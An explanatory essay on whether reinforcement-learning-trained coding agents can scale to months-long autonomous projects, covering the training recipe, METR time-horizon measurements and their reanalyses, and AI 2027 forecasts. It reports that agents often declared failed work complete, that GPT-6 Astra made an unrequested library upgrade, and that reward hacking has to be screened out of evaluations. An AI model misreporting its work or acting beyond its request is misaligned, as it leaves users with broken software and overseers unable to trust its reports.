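# Can language models trained with reinforcement learning reach long-horizon autonomous coding, or is a new paradigm needed?

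## What is the current recipe, and what would count as a paradigm shift?

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text). It reads, edits and runs software until it has finished a task that a person described. Developers now routinely give these agents ordinary bugs to fix and features to build, and the best agents pass most of the tests in many coding benchmarks. Some people expect the same methods, with larger training runs and steady engineering, to produce an agent that can take over a software project that would occupy a skilled person for months. Others expect progress to stall well short of that until somebody finds a new approach.

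Results on short tasks show why the question has become pressing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and for a while every major developer reported its score on it. The best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then dropped the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests and models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken and withdrew that recommendation too.

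Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them, even if some tasks remain unsolved. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) re-scores released runs from eight benchmarks and traces much of the saturation to pass/fail grading, which hides differences that a finer score would show. Scores drop sharply on longer work. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. Every agent solved fewer than 30% of them, although the models they tested in the first half of 2026 have since had successors.

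### The recipe, followed through one bug

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained a coding agent, and includes a bug from its own engineers' work. A program runs a scoring job and tries again if the job fails, up to three times. A developer complains that the second and third attempts succeeded, yet the program still reported that it had failed after three attempts. The complaint is a couple of lines long and comes with a pointer to the code and some server logs, which are full of unrelated warnings. The bug comes from esbuild, a tool that translates newer code into an older form, and not from the code itself. The translated code doesn't clear an error between attempts, so the program raises the old error even after a later attempt has succeeded.

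To find this, an agent must already know what a retry loop is for, how JavaScript handles errors, and that tools like esbuild rewrite code before it runs. It gets this background from pretraining, in which developers have the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in huge amounts of text and code, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, and continued its pretraining on a mixture that was mostly code. In a side experiment, the team gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of this extra pretraining, then put each through an identical run of reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code before reinforcement learning, the more reward it earned afterwards. An improvement in either stage can therefore lead to a better agent.

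A freshly pretrained model can plausibly continue a bug report, but continuing the report doesn't fix the bug. To train the model to fix bugs, reinforcement learning has it attempt a task many times and makes the actions in the more successful attempts more likely. For code, success is usually determined by a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite, and rewards based on a verifier are called verifiable rewards. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines a training task as a description, an environment in which the code runs, and a verifier with two kinds of test. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and must keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else earns no reward. For the retry bug, a suitable test would make the first attempt fail and the second succeed, then check that no error comes out at the end.

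*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained the model of that name using 64 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each software problem, with up to 200 turns in each. Such training is resource-intensive because every reward requires starting an isolated machine and running the tests after tens to hundreds of tool calls, as *Rufus-Air* (2026) explains. It also provides little feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts pretraining, which gives the model something to learn from at every token, with a pass/fail check, which gives it one bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. Not all rewards used in practice are verifiable. Cursor, for example, also rewards coding style and clear communication, and penalises habits such as opening a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

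The third ingredient is reasoning in text. Faced with the retry bug, an agent might write that it suspects the loop, work through it line by line, find nothing wrong, and turn to how esbuild handles the code. This writing doesn't change the code, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly separates text from actions that fetch information or alter the environment. But everything the model produces afterwards depends on the text already there, so even a failed line of reasoning can affect the next step. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review quoted by Willison (2025), describes these habits as strategies that models developed spontaneously when trained with verifiable rewards, and says this training became a major stage in 2025. Cursor adds a length penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that the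 model learns to handle easy requests quickly and still has room to think on hard ones.

A language model only produces text, so to do something like open a log file it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory files. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. The model writes a tool call, the scaffold executes it and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. *LoLBench* (2026) traces this alternation of reasoning and action to ReAct, a method from 2022. Claude Code and Codex are two commercial products that work this way. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once (its context window), so on a long job Composer 2 summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. Cursor trains the model to write these summaries by applying the final reward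 to the whole chain, summaries included, and it trains the model in the same scaffold that its customers use.

Fixing a bug doesn't change the model's weights. An agent that tracked down the esbuild fault on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday unless the scaffold saved a note and adds it to the model's context.

### What long-horizon autonomous coding demands

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly describe autonomy by the length of the tasks that agents finish reliably. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it finishes with a stated probability. The agent's own running time doesn't show how much it can do, since an agent can run all weekend and achieve nothing. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. Each request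 had a time budget of two to four hours and started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. For the same model and request, failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones. The most successful model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the individual requests and 18.5% of the whole chains.

Much of the difficulty lies in finding one's way around a codebase. Tasks in Cursor's own benchmark have a median description of 390 characters and a median change of 181 lines. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, the median change is 7 to 10 lines, and descriptions in public benchmarks are several times as long as Cursor's. A real request thus tends to involve more work and less explanation. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) quotes the researcher Alex Gu, who points out that each company's codebase has its own conventions, which a model trained on public code has not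 seen. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still can't learn those private conventions from public code. Some of what an engineer knows is not in the code at all. The programmer Edward Yang observes on ezyang's blog (2026) that a model may have to talk to people to get it, or push a feature to production and see what happens.

Design choices also matter, and their quality shows only later. One of Zeng and colleagues' chains starts with an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and updates it in steps to 5.5. Version 5.3 adds a separate integer type and changes the results of some arithmetic. An agent that built its 5.1 interpreter around a single kind of number then has to rework code in many places. Version upgrades were the hardest family of tasks in the benchmark, and no model completed more than 8.8% of its attempts at them. *SWE-CI* (2026) applies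 the same idea to 100 tasks from real repositories, with histories that average 233 days and 71 commits, to test whether code stays correct as its requirements change. A one-off bug fix can't test this because it ends before the code has to change again.

Mistakes are certain over that much work, so catching them matters a great deal. In one run that Zeng and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, and two web requests began to go to the wrong place. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the program's behaviour with the original, found the difference and undid the change. An agent may also need to catch mistakes it didn't make. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts agents from 198 states in which an earlier agent had submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. The new agent gets the original request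 and the faulty work, with no warning that anything is wrong.

Finally, the agent has to judge when to stop. The retry bug is fixed when the false error message goes away, but larger projects seldom have such a clear end point. Zeng and colleagues found that only 12% of failed requests ran close to the time limit. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming. The agents had mostly checked their work against public tests or tests they wrote themselves. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout engine that passed every public test but got one feature wrong. Only 2 public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests. Better models judge this more accurately. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported a request as complete without reservation, the work failed verification 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7.

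Long-horizon autonomous coding means taking a project of weeks or months from a loose request to working software, with no person to explain the codebase, veto a bad design, point out errors or declare the job finished.

### Three claims and three sizes of change

A sceptic can quote a figure like 18.5% in support of three quite different claims, and people often slide from one to another.

The boldest claim is that the current recipe will never produce agents that can complete months-long projects, however much anyone spends on it. One agent that was built with this recipe and reliably finished such projects would refute the claim. Past failures can't prove it, because the next model may succeed, so supporting it requires an argument for why the method has a limit.

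A milder claim is that the current recipe will reach long-horizon autonomous coding, but progress won't be smooth. It might slow when tasks grow from days to weeks and pick up again once training catches up, or it might come in jumps. Someone who holds this view can agree with the optimists about everything except the date, which they doubt can be forecast by extending the trend in past results.

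The remaining claim is that the current recipe will reach long-horizon autonomous coding only if something is added to it. The usual candidate is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run by the developer. In practice, the gap between this view and optimism depends on how hard the addition is to build. If a lab can build it in a year, sceptics may be right that the current recipe is not enough, and autonomous coding may still arrive when optimists expect it.

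If larger training runs alone took agents from completing a fifth of the chains to completing nearly all of them, that would cast doubt on the claims that there is a ceiling and that an added part is needed, but not on the claim that the curve is uneven. A plateau of a year or two would be consistent with all three claims.

It also matters how large a change people have in mind. More scale means more compute, data and training tasks, and the ordinary engineering that goes with them. A new component adds something the language model lacks while keeping the model in place. A replacement stops using the language model as the foundation. The borders between these are not always clear. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert describes a step between scaling existing methods and true continual learning, which is reinforcement learning on tasks where feedback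 takes hours or days to arrive. It uses the same basic method, but he expected it to need major discoveries. He also notes that if labs release models more often from ever longer training runs, which counts here as more scale, the result will feel like continual learning without being it.

The term "paradigm shift" has no settled meaning. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the move from training on single responses to training on many-step tasks, which is already part of the current recipe. Lambert applies it to reasoning models, which came from pushing much harder on an idea that already worked. If those were paradigm shifts, another would be unsurprising, and the claim that one is needed would mean little. The claim is more informative if the term covers only changes that more compute, data and ordinary engineering would not produce by themselves. Replacing the current recipe would count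 under this definition, while new components have to be judged case by case. Cursor's trained summaries don't qualify because the existing reward produced them, but a reliable way for a model to update its own weights from daily work probably would.

The main camps fall at different points along this range. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the leading labs are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks will produce general skill at open-ended work. In June 2025, Lambert expected further gains from scale but leaned towards pessimism about tasks with rare feedback. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but still holds that present models lack basic learning abilities. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard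 Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed set out their plan for an entirely different foundation, in which agents learn continually from their own experience.

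## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured, and how fast has it grown?

A percentage score on a benchmark depends on which problems its makers chose, so it gives little idea of how much more one model can do than another. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering a wide range of school and university subjects, on which GPT-2 scored 32% and GPT-4 scored 86%. METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On that scale, GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks of about three hours, some 5,400 times as long.

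Long-horizon autonomous coding means completing projects that would take a skilled person weeks or months, so the goal can be measured in the same unit as METR's figures. If those figures grow steadily and an hour on METR's scale means roughly the same thing at every task length, the trend gives some idea of how far away the goal is. Both conditions need checking.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

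METR starts with a suite of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The suite it used in the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies. One of the longest, at about 30 hours, is to repair the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

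Each task has to be self-contained, have a result that a program can check, and be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems would not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

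METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, times of 1, 4 and 16 hours give a task length of 4 hours, while their ordinary average is 7. For the 29% of tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

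These people start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do everything an established employee does in a working day.

METR then gives the model a scaffold to make it an agent, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent on every task in the main set, usually six to eight times per task. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. Staff and automated tools look for reward hacks, in which the agent earns a pass without really doing the task, and change the score where necessary. The agent's speed doesn't affect the result, though agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

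The outcome is a long table of passes and fails, each with a human time beside it. To summarize it, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Fitting the formula means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Every doubling of t, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty, multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β).

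METR gives less weight to each task that is a variation on a common theme, so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit. To get a confidence interval, it recalculates the horizon on many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs, and records how much the result varies.

Among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others, so its chance on any one task is not necessarily 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Running an agent again on a task it has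 failed will therefore often produce another failure.

### A worked example

METR's early figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

The longer horizon is 13.8 times the shorter, and log₂(13.8) is 3.79. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so β × 3.79 must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. That makes β about 0.37, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 31%. For a 40-hour task, log₂(14.5/40) is −1.46. Multiplying by β gives −0.54, and the formula then gives p = 1/(1 + exp(0.54)), or about 37%. (It is a coincidence that β and p are both 0.37.)

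The same calculation gives a 22% success rate on tasks of 160 hours and 7% on tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. These figures are too unreliable to plan around, because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Even the 40-hour figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond that length.

The horizon was also very uncertain. METR soon revised it to about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. With β held at 0.37, a 5.3-hour horizon implies 26% success on 40-hour tasks, and a 66-hour horizon implies 57%.

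The slope is at least as uncertain, in large part because of short tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. In a March 2026 research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the formula, those changes reduce the predicted success rate on 40-hour tasks from about a third to about a fifth, even though the model's performance on long tasks is unchanged. Part of the nearly fourteenfold gap between the two early horizons also comes from how the curve fits failures on short tasks, rather than from the agent's unreliability.

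### From seven months to less than four

METR published its first horizon chart in March 2025. The horizons of the best models from 2019 onwards lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every seven months. METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which rises ever faster, but both fitted much worse. It didn't rely on an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no sign of a slowdown. Without one, small differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

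Growth already seemed to be speeding up in 2025. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that task length was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, many of which had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from about 21 hours to about 12, while its horizon moved only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

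The doubling time changed more than most of the horizons did, at least for recent models:

| Models included in the trend | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (interval 129–211) | 131 days (interval 107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row could hardly have changed, because METR kept the original estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, the new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. One version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR attributes the change in the trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The two trends from 2023 rest on mostly the same models, so much of the roughly one-fifth drop in that doubling time probably comes from which tasks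 METR happened to include. The starting year matters even more, because a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that several other metrics also sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It adds that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so they are among the easier ones to verify.

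By the spring of 2026 the new suite was almost too easy to measure models' ability. Lee explains that saturation affects a time horizon differently from an ordinary score, because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability. When few such tasks remain, the top of the interval rises sharply, as it did for Opus 4.6, to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the early 14.5-hour estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the estimates are also noisy because there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more of the long tasks' human times are guesses.

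In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits its own trend to METR's data and follows METR's rule by leaving out any model above 16 hours. This prevents the least reliable measurements from affecting the trend, but it also excludes the strongest models.

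Adding longer tasks was the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended work, including judgment tasks on which models still did worse than people.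 The horizon continued to grow exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

That pace multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. As a rough check, going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, and at most nine and a half months passed between the release of Opus 4.6 and the November update, which implies a doubling at least every five and a half months. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 20 hours, there was only one doubling in that time, so these two models alone can't rule out the old seven-month trend. The evidence for a faster pace comes from the longer run of models since 2023. Still, the 40-hour horizon came earlier than Lee projected in April, when he extended a doubling time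 of six or seven months and got 2027 for tasks of that length.

### How well the figures survive reanalysis

The human times used to measure task length are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because their recorded times happen to be too high. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

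Barry estimated the size of this effect in two ways. First, he shortened every task above eight hours to exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't explain the high figures. He also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without any noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the best models, although he couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

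He also tried reasonable alternatives to METR's logistic curve, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave all models the same slope, which suggests that METR's separate slopes add more noise than information. That makes any forecast that depends on one model's slope, like the 37% in the worked example, even less reliable.

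Task selection mattered at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model may have seen the public tasks in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of the difference came from a few tasks that involve optimizing machine-learning code, which the model is generally good at. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move the result. He considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published intervals do include it.

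The same note explains why METR revised its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. METR's fitting code had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

None of this necessarily changes the doubling time. If every task really took twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double, and the line on the chart would move up without becoming steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed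 human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction is similar in size to Barry's but in the opposite direction.

Errors in the measured horizon only modestly affect forecast dates. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts the date it reaches a given length by a little over four months. An error in the doubling time grows with every further doubling. Going from a 40-hour work week to a 167-hour work month takes about two doublings, which is seven months at the recent pace and more than fourteen at the original one.

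Only errors that change with the length of the task could distort the doubling time. Barry's overestimated long tasks, for example, would make growth look faster than it is. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that more skilled people worked on the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than an average engineer, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. This can't be tested with METR's public data.

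METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead let the data determine how difficulty changes with human time, using a spline, a flexible curve that they constrained never to slope downwards. They combined it with item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their statistical models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than METR's approach on all twelve measures they used, although for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

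The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The correction changes the estimates for the strongest models very little, but it greatly changes those for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and moves some of these estimates outside METR's confidence intervals.

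The flat stretch probably didn't create the apparent acceleration of 2024, when models were passing through it. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's published horizons, the two series were almost identical. METR's straight-line fit had smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart in effect tracked ability, but the number of minutes attached to some of the points was wrong.

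Human time is a useful scale for software tasks only because it predicts fairly well how difficult a task is for AI models. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to AI success. Within software, the evidence for the roughly straight relationship ends at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should continue for longer tasks, where the curve might flatten again or become much steeper. The work-week horizon of November 2026 is beyond the 30-hour limit. Repeating their analysis on METR's new tasks would show whether going from 5 hours to 50 requires about as much added ability as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours did.

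## Why might progress on short tasks not carry on smoothly to much longer ones?

By November 2026 the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. A working year is 50 times as long. Extending METR's trend that far requires three assumptions, all of which sceptics have challenged: that success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects, that the length of task that models can finish keeps growing in the same way, and that labs can keep supplying whatever has made it grow.

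### From a saturated benchmark to the job

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real projects hard, so a model can saturate one and still be a poor engineer. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate how long it would take to get from saturating a benchmark to a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A superhuman coder is a more demanding goal than long-horizon autonomous coding, but most of the steps towards it are the same.

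Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR that are scored on a continuous scale rather than pass or fail. The median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed the abilities a system with that score would still lack and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates with the same method.

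| Gap | What the system must be able to do | Lifland: median (80% range) | Jurkovic: median | FutureSearch: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects at 80% reliability, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
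| Parallel projects | The same across several connected codebases | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same on an AI company's own projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same with 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

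Every milestone includes the ones before it, so a system has to reach them in order and the waiting times add up. A simulation repeatedly draws a length for each gap from a distribution with a long upper tail. The gap lengths are correlated, because if one ability proves hard to add, the others probably will too. The simulation then converts each total into calendar time, assuming that AI speeds up AI research more and more. Without that assumption, Lifland's median would be four years later.

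The method gave median forecasts of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorses the method but gives an overall forecast of November 2033, which also accounts for factors outside the model.

The forecasters roughly agreed on how long agents would take to reach the required time horizon, with estimates of 13 to 18 months. For everything else, Jurkovic added about 17 months, Lifland 25 and FutureSearch 62. They disagreed mainly about abilities that METR's chart doesn't measure, and even in Jurkovic's forecast those account for half of the total time. Cost and speed matter less if the question is only whether agents can do the work, but leaving them out shortens the totals by only 6 to 14 months.

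The largest disagreement is over feedback. RE-Bench lets agents check their score whenever they like. FutureSearch points out that agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so much of the agents' success may depend on frequent scoring that real projects don't offer. Lifland guessed that losing the ability to make many attempts and keep the best-scoring one would set agents back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10, because vaguely defined real work is harder still, and then by 10% to 50%, because a system that can already handle month-long projects would have learned most of what it needs. This gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which is a reasoned guess based on little data.

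This method already allows for the sceptic's point that a benchmark isn't the job, by treating the difference as a delay. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at knowing in advance which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once a system has crossed the ones on their list. For example, people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. One of the forecast's authors accepted chess as a warning, but replied that it had been more obvious with earlier benchmarks that solving them would be nowhere near enough for superhuman coding. The forecast's row for "everything else" allows for surprises, and FutureSearch's allowance is nearly three times Lifland's.

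Some of the gap remained in November 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation is closer to research than to programming, but the sceptics' worry still applies because the agent has no test to check whether its work is good.

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method, which accounts for the gap by requiring a longer horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, equivalent to ten years on tasks like METR's. Jurkovic thought a month and a half on METR's tasks would be enough. Their requirements on METR's tasks differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take 25 months at four months each. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon marks the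 point at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. They now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds programmers up.

### How much the shape of the curve matters

Two people who agree on the required horizon can still disagree by years about when models will reach it if they expect different growth curves. Growth is exponential if every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and subexponential if each takes more. Subexponential growth in this sense never stops, whereas a horizon with a ceiling would follow an S-shaped curve.

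Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the goal is a work-year of 2,000 hours. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at four months each. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 21 months, and the last doubling takes about two months. If each later doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the total is about 38 months, and the last takes about seven. Starting from a 40-hour work week leaves 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at a constant pace, 18 months if the doublings speed up at the same rate, and 28 months if they slow down.

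The required reliability matters about as much as the shape of the trend. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's early finding that a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a work-year about nine months after the 50% horizon.

The choice of shape matters far more over longer distances. Lifland gave exponential and faster-than-exponential growth a 45% chance each, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for slowing growth. In the faster-than-exponential case, they had each doubling take 10% less time than the last. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what that implies. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

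T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/α, which is 45 months with the forecast's central values of 4.5 months and 10%. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whether it began at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond, and the curve passes every target before then. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

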